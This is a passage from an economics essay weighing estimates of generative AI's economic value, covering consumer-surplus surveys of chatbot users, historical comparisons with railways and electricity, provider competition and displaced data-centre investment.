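Past estimates of this kind were too low in some ways and too high in others. The main reason to expect Acemoglu's figure to be too low is that AI can help people invent things. This is the central complaint of the critical essay, which argues that even a moderate shift towards computing-intensive research could double productivity growth. Baily, Byrne and colleagues class generative AI as both a general purpose technology and an invention that makes inventing easier, though they expect it to spread slowly. Spillovers accounted for almost half of what Crafts credited to electricity, and a formula that covers only existing tasks leaves them out.

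Distortions could also raise the figure. When Hornbeck and Rotemberg allowed for businesses that were too small, the estimated loss from having no railways rose to three times Fogel's, even if nobody left the country. The same multiple would turn Acemoglu's 0.66 per cent into about 2 per cent. But railways helped undersized businesses to expand. If AI instead leads them to shed workers who then find less valuable jobs, distortions would reduce the gain. Goldman Sachs has found that, across American industries outside manufacturing, employment now tends to grow more slowly where more firms use AI. This is only a correlation, but it suggests a smaller gain.

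The forecasts also leave out the value of new goods. Economists have tried to measure part of it directly. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, offered representative samples of American adults money to give up AI chatbots for a month, and recorded how much it took. On average, users wanted $98 in July 2025 and $124.50 in March 2026. The number of adult users rose from 98 million to 115 million over the same period. The consumer surplus in 2026 was therefore

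115 million × $124.50 × 12 ≈ $172 billion a year

up from $116 billion in 2025. It is about half of 1 per cent of GDP, or three months' growth, and most of it never appears in GDP because so many people use the free versions. In an earlier calculation for 2024, Collis put the surplus at $97 billion and the companies' American revenue at about $7 billion, so that users received 93 per cent of the total.

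These averages depend on a small group of enthusiasts. The median user wanted only $11.40 in 2026, a tenth of the average, and $3.40 in 2025. In survey figures Collis presented, about 44 per cent of users would have given up AI for a month for one dollar, while 12 per cent would have refused $400. That 12 per cent accounts for at least $49 of the $98 average, so the average depends heavily on how far above $400 they really value it.

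The question is also about losing AI rather than never having had it. Someone who has reorganised their work around a chatbot would badly miss it if they lost it for a month. Part of AI's value may come from keeping up with colleagues and classmates who use it, which nobody would need to do in a world without AI.

### What people would have used instead

Experience with older technologies also gives us reason to lower the forecasts for AI. Acemoglu compares AI with the way people do each task now, but over ten years people without AI would have improved their other tools. Search engines, translation software and ordinary automation were already improving before chatbots arrived, and firms could also have sent more office work to cheaper countries. Ford's assembly line looks less valuable once we allow for the savings that car makers were finding in other ways, and AI's value needs the same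 correction. The correction is larger for routine letters and customer service, where good alternatives exist, than for work such as drug research, where AI may do things that no other tool could.

Individual AI companies are easier to replace than AI itself. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) analyses card payments by 174 million American consumers. About 2.9 per cent were paying for at least one major AI service in April 2026, and between 20 and 45 per cent of a provider's customers stayed for a year. Customers switch more often around major model releases and increasingly treat the services as interchangeable. This should keep prices low and leave much of the gain with users, including those abroad, as happened with British cotton.

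Allowing for displaced investment lowers the figures most when forecasters include the return on data centres and software. Americans now spend about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 per cent of GDP, on data centres and the equipment that fills them. As with railways, that money could have earned a return elsewhere. This spending is above trend by 1.3 per cent of GDP, while other private investment has fallen by 0.7 per cent of GDP. If AI caused all of that fall, a little over half of the extra investment replaced spending on things like factories, offices and houses, and the country has lost whatever they would have produced.
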